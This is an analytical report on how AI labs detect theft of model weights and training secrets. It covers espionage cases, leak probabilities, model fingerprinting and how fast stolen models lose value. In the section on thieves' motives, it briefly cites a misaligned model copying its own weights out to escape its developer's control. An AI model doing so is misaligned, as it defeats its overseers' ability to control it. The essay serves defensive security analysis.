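Undetected intrusions are hard to count. Jeffrey Ladish, formerly on Anthropic's security team, argued in his 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that victims never detect most attacks by states. His evidence was that most names on leaked NSA target lists have never appeared in public reports of break-ins. This is suggestive, but the NSA may not have attacked every target on its lists, and some victims may have noticed and kept quiet. Ladish also expected that states had already stolen model weights or other important secrets from AI companies, but gave no specific case.

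The four historical cases are subject to the same selection effect. We know about them because something eventually went wrong for the thief or the thief's allies published the material.

### What this means for model weights

The CIA case is some evidence that large files are harder to steal. The task force judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold" folder, which held the finished versions of the tools. One reason was that the folder, at several terabytes, was harder to export. But it was also better protected than the rest, so we can't tell how much its size mattered.

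The F-35 thieves took terabytes from contractors' networks nearly twenty years ago, when connections were slower. That is about as much data as the two-terabyte weights file in Dean's comparison. The size of a weights file therefore protects a lab mainly if someone limits or monitors outgoing data. A partial theft is less useful with weights than with blueprints. A third of an aircraft's design is useful to a thief, but a model missing two thirds of its weights generally won't work, so the thief has to keep going until nearly the whole file is out.

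Once its weights have been copied, a lab is probably less likely to discover the theft than Microsoft was. The hackers had to use the stolen key on Microsoft's own servers, where they left traces in the logs. After Microsoft cancelled the key, only an intruder would still try to use it, and those attempts helped investigators map the attack. A state that runs stolen weights on its own chips never has to contact the lab again, and may give no public sign that it has them. The Soviet bomb test at least showed that the Soviet Union had a bomb, though not where the design came from.

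The Soviet telegrams are a good argument for keeping records far longer than seems necessary. The US Army began storing them years before anyone could read them, and they later exposed spies nobody had suspected at the time. An AI lab can keep its own access and network logs for years, then search them if it later learns of an intruder's methods or a suspicious server address.

Outsiders, especially intelligence agencies, may also see evidence that a lab can't, such as a thief's intercepted communications or the stolen file on a foreign network. They can warn a lab more easily if it has staff with security clearances and an agreed contact. Even then, the lab shouldn't be reassured by hearing nothing. The US government didn't prosecute Hall because it wanted to protect its codebreaking, and an agency that found stolen weights on a foreign server might have a similar reason not to tell the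 lab.

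## Can the loss of algorithmic secrets be detected at all?

A lab can sometimes detect the loss of algorithmic secrets, mainly when someone copies files or plants a device. If an employee tells a rival how a training method works, the lab will usually have no record of it. The lab may suspect a leak only when the rival starts using the same method, and the rival could have obtained it legitimately.

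### Why secrets are harder to watch than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that affect how well a lab can protect a secret: its size, who has access to it, the medium that holds it, and whether outsiders can observe it. They were writing about protection, but the same properties largely determine which losses a lab can detect.

The theft of a small secret is harder to detect because security tools look for unusual transfers. An employee can memorise a few lines of pseudocode (a program sketched in plain language) or send them in a text message. A complete training pipeline is more like weights, because a thief has to copy it as files, and copying files leaves records.

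Few people need to handle the weights file, so a lab can investigate anyone who opens it unexpectedly. But engineers have to know a technique to use it. If 500 people read a design document for good reasons, a list of its readers won't help much in finding the one who leaked it.

A lab can log access to secrets in code, slides and chat messages, but not to the same secrets in people's memories. Perfect monitoring of the code could even mislead a lab, because the logs would look clean even if an engineer explained a training method over dinner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access may reveal restricted information to staff who lack permission to see it. The lab's records might show only that an employee asked the assistant a question.

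An algorithmic secret poses a problem for the lab whether it is easy or hard to observe in a finished product. Outsiders quickly noticed and copied the idea of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A lab loses an idea like that by releasing the product, so there is no intrusion to detect. A subtle training trick may leave no visible sign in the finished model. If so, outsiders can't learn it by studying the product, but the lab also can't tell from a rival's product whether the rival is using it.

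### What RAND's experts worried about

Ten of RAND's 20 experts attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed remotely in their own time. For each attack vector, or route to a secret, the experts judged, yes or no, whether each class of attacker could use it and whether a lab could counter it. The researchers combined the answers into scores from 1 to 5, then compared the attackers' scores with the defenders' to find where the draft security levels were too weak or too strong.

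The experts were most concerned about leaks through people, including spies and employees who give something away in casual conversation or a conference talk. They thought even amateurs could use several of the 44 vectors, mostly ones that depend on staff mistakes or poor lab procedures. They counted the risk from former employees among these.

Careless leaks are particularly hard to detect because the person responsible, unlike a spy, may not know there is anything to confess. An engineer who revealed too much at a party may not remember the conversation a month later.

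These findings are expert judgements about what attackers could do, not measurements of how often each kind of leak happens. The experts also gave yes-or-no answers, which don't show how confident each one was. Still, it's hard to see how anyone could collect better data on private conversations.

### How little has to leak

Dean's AI 2027 security forecast measures the theft of secrets against the most useful 10 kilobytes of text from everything a lab has learned in the past month. A lab meets a given security level if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from getting more than 1 kilobyte of that text.

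One kilobyte is about 170 words of English, which a person can say aloud in a little over a minute. At the one-megabit-per-second limit, two terabytes of weights would take about 185 days to transfer, but one kilobyte would take 8 milliseconds, so the limit is useless for protecting a compact secret.

The yardstick is useful for thinking about the problem, but a lab couldn't use it to measure its actual losses. There is no agreed way to rank a month of research, and the value of a kilobyte depends on who receives it. A competitor's engineers might need only one sentence of it to fill a gap in their own work, while most other people would get nothing from all of it.

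Dean also estimated that about 1,000 people at the leading US company could see more than a tenth of a month's most important information in 2024, and about 2,000 through 2026. In the scenario, the number falls to 200 during 2027 and to about 100 by the end of that year, as AI takes over much of the research and the government pushes for tighter security. Dean made these estimates in April 2025, and the 2027 figures describe a fictional company.

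### The chance of at least one leaker

Dean starts from the assumption that 0.5% of the people with this access are passing information to a foreign rival, either willingly or under pressure. That is roughly the proportion of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the atomic bomb. If each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking, each has a 99.5% chance of not leaking. The chance of at least one leaker among *n* people is then

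1 − 0.995ⁿ.

| People with access | If 0.1% leak | If 0.5% leak | If 1% leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

If each person has a 0.5% chance of being a leaker, a lab that wants less than a 5% chance of a leaker among those who know a secret can share it with at most ten people. This is a major reason for compartmentalisation, which means giving each person access only to the information their work requires. RAND puts compartmentalisation at the centre of its insight security levels. It also helps with detection, because if a detail that only ten people knew turns up elsewhere, the lab has ten people to question instead of a thousand.

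The formula assumes that each person's chance of leaking is independent of everyone else's. But a spy may recruit a colleague, or one intelligence agency may place several people on the same team. Suppose leakers always came in pairs, so that 200 people formed 100 pairs and each pair had a 0.5% chance of leaking. The chance of at least one leaker would fall from 63% to 39%, but any lab with a leaker would have at least two.

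The 0.5% figure is a guess. The Manhattan Project rate includes only identified spies, and some cover names in the Soviet telegrams remain unidentified. Dean's definition also leaves out careless employees and people who take what they know to a new job. Cutting the number of people with access could change the rate in either direction, because a lab can vet 20 people more thoroughly than 1,000, but a foreign agency can concentrate its efforts on those 20.

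Knowing that there is probably a leaker doesn't help much in finding one. Suppose a lab has 200 people with access, one of whom is leaking, and a screening method that catches 80% of leakers but wrongly flags 5% of honest staff. It would flag about ten honest people and probably the leaker, so each person flagged would have only about a 1 in 13 chance of being guilty. The lab could use the list to decide whom to investigate further, but it would be a terrible basis for firing people.

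### How the known cases came to light

The best-documented case is Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Much of the stolen information concerned hardware and infrastructure rather than training methods, but an AI lab would want to keep this kind of technical know-how secret too.

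Ding first uploaded files to a personal account on 21 May 2022, according to the Justice Department. Google noticed nothing until early December 2023, when its security team saw that he had uploaded 66 files. According to The Wire China's report on the trial, an investigator then questioned Ding by video call. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement about deleting any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. By then Ding had uploaded more than 14,000 pages.

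About three weeks later, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had presented a startup to investors in Beijing. Investigators went back to the logs and found the rest of the stolen files, 19 months after the first upload. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft, but Google found only the 66 files without the outside tip. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*, describing the indictment, also reports that Google learned of Ding's other business through the investor conference.

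Unlike the CIA, which had poor logs when it lost its hacking tools, Google had evidence of Ding's copying but didn't recognise it until someone told it where to look. Google's systems captured about 3 trillion data points on employee activity a day, including 6 million uploads and downloads. If a detector wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of those transfers, it would raise 600 false alarms a day. Google's software also relied partly on labels showing where a document came from, and Ding's copies lacked them. In December 2023, badge records placed Ding in a California office while Ding's work laptop was connecting from China, but Google missed the discrepancy.

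Even with those logs, prosecutors struggled to prove what Ding had stolen and for whom. They offered no evidence at the trial that he had forwarded the secrets to anyone. A defence motion said the jury had found 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets unproven (MLex, *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial*, 2026). In August, the judge overturned the seven convictions for economic espionage because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (ruling quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The seven convictions for theft stood. The judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret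 theft*).

OpenAI lost secrets in early 2023, when an intruder got into its internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions. The New York Times, which reported the breach in July 2024, said the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but made no public announcement, because the intruder had taken no customer data. They also didn't tell the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Outsiders had no way to check that belief. It isn't public how OpenAI discovered the breach.

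In the most recent case, OpenAI found a hidden recording device in an executive conference room on or around 30 September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises a Justice Department announcement, says the company concluded that someone had installed the device about two days earlier. Prosecutors allege that camera footage showed Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, near the room on several dates without permission to use it. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

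Alfozan pleaded not guilty in November to a single charge of intercepting conversations (凤凰网, *OpenAI会议室窃听案*, 2026). His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026). The defence says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026).

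Two days is very fast compared with the other cases, but the device's contents were encrypted, so finding it did not reveal what it had recorded. Unless someone can decrypt them, OpenAI may have to treat everything said in that room over those two days as possibly lost. Finding this device also doesn't rule out undiscovered ones in other rooms.

All three cases involved files, a messaging system or a physical device, all of which leave traces. None was a leak through conversation alone, although that is what RAND's experts worried about most. Important secrets may rarely leak through conversation, or they may leak often without anyone finding out. We can't tell which from the known cases, because we would expect to see much the same cases either way.

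### When a rival has the same method

Suppose a lab has found no suspicious logs or devices, but a competitor releases a model that seems to use the lab's unpublished training method. The competitor may have stolen the method, hired someone who knew it, inferred it from the lab's product or found it independently.

Lawsuits by Elon Musk's company xAI show how hard it is to distinguish theft from hiring. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that the engineer had copied confidential files before leaving. In September it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had hired xAI staff to get its secrets, which OpenAI denied. A judge dismissed the first version of the complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to file a new one. The complaint described what former xAI employees had allegedly done but did not adequately allege that OpenAI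 had encouraged them to take secrets or had used any. Even if a new employee arrives with stolen files, the lab that lost them still has to connect those files to the new employer's work.

If the employee brings only memories, there may be no files to trace. Ding told a business partner in 2022 that Google's documents were confidential but that "knowledge is not" once a person has left the job. However, US courts can treat a memorised secret as a trade secret. Employees are still free to take their general skills and experience with them, and it's often unclear whether a piece of knowledge is general skill or a secret. For example, an engineer who knows that an approach failed at one lab will naturally avoid it at the next.

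| How the rival got the method | Evidence that would point to it | How that evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Logs of unexplained copying; the same arbitrary settings or mistakes in the rival's code | Both labs may have used the same public code |
| Hiring | The rival's work began soon after a former employee joined the team | The rival may have hired that person because it was already working on the problem |
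| Inference from the product | The work began after the product's release, and independent experts can work out the method from the product too | A thief could claim to have studied the product |
| Independent discovery | Dated experiments, including failures, from before any contact with the lab's staff or product | A thief also has to run experiments to adapt a stolen method |

More than one explanation can be true at once. A rival might see from a product that an approach works, hire someone who knows roughly how it works, and work out the remaining details through its own experiments.

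A match should worry the lab more if it would be unlikely without copying. Suppose the lab initially sees a 10% chance that the rival copied its method, and thinks an honest rival would have had a 50% chance of arriving at the same method by now. If a rival that copied the method would certainly be using it, seeing the match raises the estimate only to about 18%. But if the match is an odd setting in the rival's code that an honest team would have chosen only one time in a thousand, the estimate rises to about 99%. Small, arbitrary details are therefore better evidence of copying than the big idea, because good researchers working on the same problem often have the same big ideas.

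Most of this evidence is inside the rival company. In a lawsuit between two American companies, a court can order the defendant to hand over code histories, messages and hiring records. But a US court has little power to get the same records from a foreign government's research programme, so the lab would have to rely on its own logs and whatever an intelligence agency is willing to share.

A lab can prepare to detect leaks by putting harmless, distinctive details in its documents and code, much as mapmakers have drawn invented streets to catch people copying their maps. If each team's copy has a different detail, finding one elsewhere can also indicate which copy leaked. This works best when someone copies the text or code directly, because a person explaining a method from memory will probably pass on the idea without the invented details.

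## Can a stolen model be recognised in someone else's hands?

A lab can recognise a copy of its model quite reliably if it can examine the copy's weights, and less reliably if it can only query it. Either way, the check can't happen until someone releases the model, sells access to it or lets an investigator see it.

An identical copy is easy to recognise by its hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if even one number in the file changes. A thief who trains the model a little further changes the hash, so researchers look for a model fingerprint, a measurable trait that survives such changes. According to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), fingerprints are usually tested against fine-tuning (further training), quantisation (storing the numbers less precisely), pruning (cutting out parts of the model) and merging (blending its weights with another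 model's).

### Comparing the weights

Training a model from scratch starts with random numbers and adjusts them. A thief who trains a stolen model further starts with the lab's finished numbers, and traces of those remain. A model that started from different random numbers than the lab's model should not have these traces, even if both learned from the same text.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical test for whether two models were trained independently, which anyone with the weights of both can run. The order of the units in a neural network layer is arbitrary, because shuffling them along with their connections would not change the model's answers. The test finds the most similar unit in model B for each unit in model A. If B is a copy of A, unit 1 usually pairs with unit 1, and unit 2 with unit 2. If the models are unrelated,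 every order is equally likely, so even in a layer of only ten units, the chance of all ten pairing up in the right order would be about 1 in 3.6 million, and real layers have thousands of units.

The test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs of 21 openly available models. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Meta used to train the original Llama 2. A thief could disguise a stolen model by reordering its units, so Zhu and colleagues built another version of the test that realigns the units before comparing them. This version doesn't give exact probabilities, but it still recognised related models after the researchers had retrained entire layers from scratch.

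Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare the tables of numbers that two models use to represent tokens and calculate how far one table must be rotated to line up with the other. Related models need very little rotation. On LeaFBench, a public benchmark for model fingerprints, this method made no mistakes, while four older methods that also need the weights were right 81% to 99.6% of the time. Zhang and Goldstein also added random noise to two models. The match barely weakened even when both models did little better than guessing on a multiple-choice exam, so a thief who tried to hide a model this way would ruin it before the match disappeared.

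Some weight-based fingerprints are less durable. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two of them gave clearly lower scores for some heavily fine-tuned models.

A match also doesn't show who copied whom, or whether both models descend from a third. Zhang and Goldstein say their method can't yet reconstruct how models descend from one another. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tries to distinguish models built on the same base from models that only belong to the same series. In a dispute, a lab would still need dated records of its own training to show that its model came first.

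A lab may not want to give an outside auditor its secret weights, but the auditor might not need all of them. Zhang and Goldstein's method compares one pair of matrices (tables of weights) at a time. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reduces one matrix in each layer to a single number, so the lab might only need to share those numbers.

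### Comparing the answers

If the suspect model is available only as an online service, the lab can send chosen prompts to both that model and its own and compare the answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) distinguishes methods that only prompt the two models from methods that also use the original model's weights to design the prompts. The lab has its own weights, so it can use either kind with just a customer account on the suspect's service.

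Questions about obscure training data work best for recognising a stolen model. Zhang and Goldstein mention a dispute over whether Llama3-V came from MiniCPM, a Chinese model. The accusers asked Llama3-V for the modern equivalents of rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing. Few unrelated models would have learned these equivalents.

Ordinary questions are much less useful, because models from different developers often give nearly identical answers to open-ended prompts. A service's operator can also change a model's answers without changing its weights, such as by adding hidden instructions or search results to each request. LeaFBench, the collection of 149 models used in *Reading Between the Lines*, includes such cases. Similar answers can help a lab decide which models to investigate, but they rarely prove copying.

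### Planting secret answers

A lab can also train its model to give particular answers to a few strange prompts, though it has to do this before the theft. If a suspect model gives the same answers, it probably came from the lab's model. The lab again needs only a customer account to check.

Recent tests give conflicting results on how well planted answers survive. *KinGuard* (2026) found that two passes of fine-tuning on public datasets of up to 52,000 examples erased all the answers planted by an older method, Chain & Hash, and *DNF* (2026) also found that none survived fine-tuning. But the papers differ on another older method, Instructional Fingerprinting. *KinGuard* found one version of it unreliable after fine-tuning and quickly erased by merging, while *DNF* found that all of its answers survived fine-tuning and that it held up well under merging. The papers used different models and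 training data, which may explain the difference.

Compression seems to be less of a threat. Planted answers still worked after quantisation in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), and *EverTracer* (2025) found that Chain & Hash held up fairly consistently under four kinds of pruning.

Each of these four papers reports good results for a method it introduces, so tests by outsiders would be stronger evidence. The fine-tuning in *KinGuard* and *DNF* was also light compared with Llemma's 750 billion tokens. A rival lab that stole a model could train it far more than these researchers did.

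### How much a match proves

Suppose an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving each planted answer. If the answers are independent, the chance that it gives all ten is

(1/1,000)¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰.

The lab can recognise its model even if some of the ten answers don't survive. There are 210 ways to choose six prompts out of ten, so the chance that an unrelated model gives at least six of the answers is about 210 × 10⁻¹⁸, or 1 in 5 quadrillion. Even if the lab tested a million unrelated models, the chance that any of them matched that well would be about 1 in 5 billion.

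Multiplying the chances is valid only if one match doesn't make the others more likely. If all ten planted answers were the word "violet", an unrelated model that answered nonsense prompts with "violet" would match all ten, and the chance of such a false match might be 1 in 1,000. A lab should therefore choose each answer separately and at random.

The lab also needs a basis for the 1 in 1,000 figure. It can estimate the rate by trying the prompts on models it knows are unrelated. If it sees no matches in 3,000 independent tries, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. With fewer tries, it should assume a higher rate.

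Secrecy matters because anyone who knows the prompts can interfere with the test. A thief could train the model to stop giving the answers, or block those prompts. Someone else could train an innocent company's model to give them. If the list had appeared online, an unrelated model might have learned it from its training text. If that happened to one model in a million, using more prompts could not reduce the chance of a false match below 10⁻⁶. Testing a suspect model also reveals the prompts to whoever runs the service, so a lab should plant extra prompts and keep them in reserve.

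The lab should settle its list of prompts before testing any suspect model. If it tried 10,000 prompts on an unrelated model, it would expect about ten matches by chance, and if it reported only those ten, they would look like overwhelming evidence. It can avoid suspicion of picking prompts this way by publishing a hash of the list when it finishes its own model. The hash doesn't reveal the prompts, but it lets the lab show later that it hasn't changed them.

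A figure of 10⁻³⁰ is only the probability of a match by coincidence. The suspect may have had permission to use the model, the list may have leaked, or the tester may have made a mistake, and each of these is far more likely than 10⁻³⁰. The same applies to weight comparisons, where Zhang and Goldstein report a probability of 10⁻³⁶¹⁰⁴⁹ for one pair of related models. When the probability is this small, an investigator can disregard coincidence and should look into the other explanations.

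### Llama, miqu and Pangu

People could recognise the Llama weights that leaked in 2023 without a fingerprint, because the files were shared openly under the model's real name. Someone had posted a download link on the forum 4chan about a week after Meta began offering the weights to researchers.

The origin of the model known as "miqu" was less obvious. An anonymous user uploaded it to the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in January 2024, and people noticed that it resembled a model from the French company Mistral. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then wrote on X that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it, and that Mistral had made it by retraining Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues later confirmed from the weights that miqu descends from Llama 2, Meta's published model, but it was Mensch's admission that established it was Mistral's. Because the leak came from a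 customer, the logs on Mistral's own servers might have contained nothing unusual.

In July 2025, a little-known group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Qwen-2.5 14B, which Alibaba had published. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) measured how widely the weights vary in each layer's attention matrices, the parts of the model that relate words to each other. It then compared how this spread rises and falls from layer to layer in different models. The patterns in Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most other pairs of models in the study scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

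Huawei's AI research lab denied the accusation the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site, reported that the accusers had also pointed to a copyright notice in Huawei's released code that named Alibaba's Qwen team. Huawei said it had properly licensed and marked the open-source code it used (The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some code, but not much evidence that it copied the weights.

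The correlation deserves to be taken seriously because the same fingerprint was right 99.6% of the time when Zhang and Goldstein tested it on LeaFBench. But 0.927 is a similarity score and doesn't give the probability of coincidence. Pairs within the Qwen family scored as high as 0.9, so Pangu would stand out much less among models with similar designs and training recipes than it does among all the models in the study. The accusation later disappeared from GitHub, and the February 2026 version of Zhang and Goldstein's paper still listed Pangu as a model of "unclear origin". Even if the accusers were right, Huawei would have reused a public model without credit, not stolen secret weights.

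### Copied or distilled?

A distilled model learns from another model's answers and may behave like it, but its training began from its own random starting weights. Zhu and colleagues therefore count a distilled model as independent of its teacher. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models using two sets of starting weights and two datasets, and their method found a relationship only between models with the same starting weights.

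| Suspect model | Weight comparison | Similar answers | Planted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, then modified | Match, unless the changes were extreme or designed to hide it | Likely | Match, if the answers survived |
| Distilled from the original | No match | Likely | Probably no match, unless the distillation data included the secret prompts |
| Developed independently | No match | Possible | No match |

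*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies' September advisory, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. The companies have allegedly extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, partly through resellers that helped them get around regional restrictions. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

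The advisory is unusually specific, but at least some of its dates or model names look wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. The broader accusation could still be right.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and said the country's AI progress came from self-reliance. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's commerce ministry defended distillation more than it denied that it had happened, calling it a common and neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).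 As of 10 September, Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, had found no public rebuttal by the ministry or the companies of the specific claims.

A lab is more likely to notice distillation than the use of stolen weights. A company that distils a model has to keep sending requests to the lab's service, usually in large numbers. The agencies advise labs to look for accounts whose use is out of proportion to their subscriptions, and to exchange findings with other providers. A thief with the weights sends the lab no requests, and can distil the stolen model into a new one and release that instead. Comparing the new model's weights with the original's would show no connection to the lab.

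### Copies that nobody can test

If a thief publishes a stolen model, the lab can compare its weights with those of its own model. A strong match with a model the lab never released or licensed is close to proof of copying. If the thief sells access without publishing the weights, the lab can query the model to see whether it gives the answers the lab planted. This evidence does not settle what the lab can do about the theft, in court or elsewhere.

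Neither test works on a model that a government runs privately for its spies or researchers, because the lab has nothing to test unless an intelligence agency finds the file and asks the lab to check it. In case that happens, the lab should keep the weights of every important saved version, along with its secret prompts.

Checking public models therefore tells a lab little about whether a theft happened. Suppose the lab thinks there is a 30% chance that someone has stolen its weights, one thief in ten releases a stolen model, and the lab would recognise every released copy. Finding no match would lower its estimate only to about 28%. If the most likely thief is a state that would never release the model, finding no match should hardly change the estimate.

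## How long does a stolen model or secret stay valuable?

A stolen model can lose most of its commercial value within a few months, while a stolen training method may stay useful for years. How long the value lasts depends on what the thief wants to do and what they could have had without stealing. Anyone can download fairly good models for free, so a thief benefits only from how much better the stolen model is.

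### What a thief might want

Money is a weak motive for a thief with too few chips to compete on price. A stolen model that the lab had not yet released might attract customers for a while, but Banerjee expects the lab would win them back by releasing its best model. Another government might pay $100 million or more for the stolen model, but Banerjee doubts it would be worth that much if free models are only a couple of months behind.

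A rival lab might want the model for its own research. The weights reveal few of the developer's methods, but Banerjee sees "decent value" in stealing an unreleased model that can speed up AI research.

Governments could also use a stolen model for military or intelligence work, and Banerjee mentions mass surveillance and weapons development. Terrorists might want help with a biological weapon, which particularly concerned Nevo in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris. Banerjee also lists activists who would publish the weights on principle, and a misaligned model that copies itself out to escape its developer's control.

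Nevo and Banerjee differ most on competition. Nevo said that stealing a model might give an attacker "years of advantage" over where they would otherwise have been, and valued the weights at hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Nevo was comparing the theft with the cost of building such a model, whereas Banerjee compares it with the best model the thief could download. Nevo also worried most about misuse, while Banerjee sees the clearest gain for a country that uses the stolen model to catch up in AI.

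Banerjee's comparison seems better for a thief who wants to compete, since anyone can download a free model instead of building one. By that comparison, the value of stolen weights depends on how far the free models are behind the stolen one.

### How quickly a stolen model ages

Open-weight models are those whose developers publish the weights. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests, then looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

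Anthropic released Fable 5.1 around 1 September, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. Someone who stole Fable 5.1 on the day of its release would have had about 64 days before a model with an equally good score was free to download. Someone who stole it three months before its release would have had about five months. Raschka notes that labs may reach a score privately before they release a model that matches it.

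Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found in May that the gap had averaged four months on its own index since January 2026, according to its *Open-weight models*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked only at hacking ability.

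| Source | Open-weight model | Gap | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | December 2026 |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | 177 days | December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Best available, on average | 4 months | January to May 2026 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 months | 2026 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | April 2026 |

The true gap may be wider than public tests show. The forum post *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests. At that ratio, Kimi's 93 days would become about six months. The post also notes that outside companies often host the open models for private tests, and that poor hosting could make the models look worse than they are.

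Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best American models in one set of coding tests, and some observers think America's lead has gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared in July, the day after the model's release. But Kimi K3 did much worse than the strongest American models at hacking in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week later. In 41 tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the strongest American models did so in 20 on average. A thief who wanted a model for hacking would thus have gained much more from stealing one of those American models than Kimi K3's coding scores suggest.

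This evidence suggests that "years of advantage" is too long an estimate for anyone who can download a model and wants it for general use. It was probably too long even when Nevo said it. In July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, which was only 71 days behind by Raschka's measure.

Getting a stolen model to work may also take up part of the short time it stays valuable. In the forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one contributor guessed that a thief with only the weights would need anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how unusual the architecture was. The contributor recalled that getting Google's open Gemma model to run properly took a fair amount of work, even with a paper describing it. But both people who answered the question at length doubted that not knowing the architecture would stop a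 thief permanently.

### How many chips the thief needs

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a thief would need 25 of them to hold two terabytes of weights, and more to run the model at a useful speed. A spy agency could easily get a few dozen chips. But a public service with millions of users, or thousands of AI agents doing research around the clock, would need far more.

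China is the obvious case because it has strong AI companies and too few chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates its supply at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s (90% range 1.8 million to 4.8 million), about an eighth of the world's total. This includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. One percent of that supply would be 28,000 chips, enough to hold about 1,100 copies of a two-terabyte model. So a chip shortage would not keep China from using a stolen model for espionage or a good deal of research, but it would limit how widely China could offer the model to the public.

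China's own factories won't close the gap in computing power soon. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much fast memory for its chips as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia about 200 times as much new computing power as Huawei in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028.

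Chip imports could increase China's AI computing power much faster than domestic production, which is one reason export policy matters after a theft. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029.

Even a thief with plenty of chips has to take some from other work to run a stolen model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for running AI models seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to run them. A company that already has a model almost as good as the stolen one may prefer to use its chips to train its next model.

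### Why secrets last longer

A stolen method keeps its value until a better one replaces it or other people discover it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. For example, a thief who learned about reinforcement learning from human feedback before its publication could have used it to improve every language model they trained from then on.

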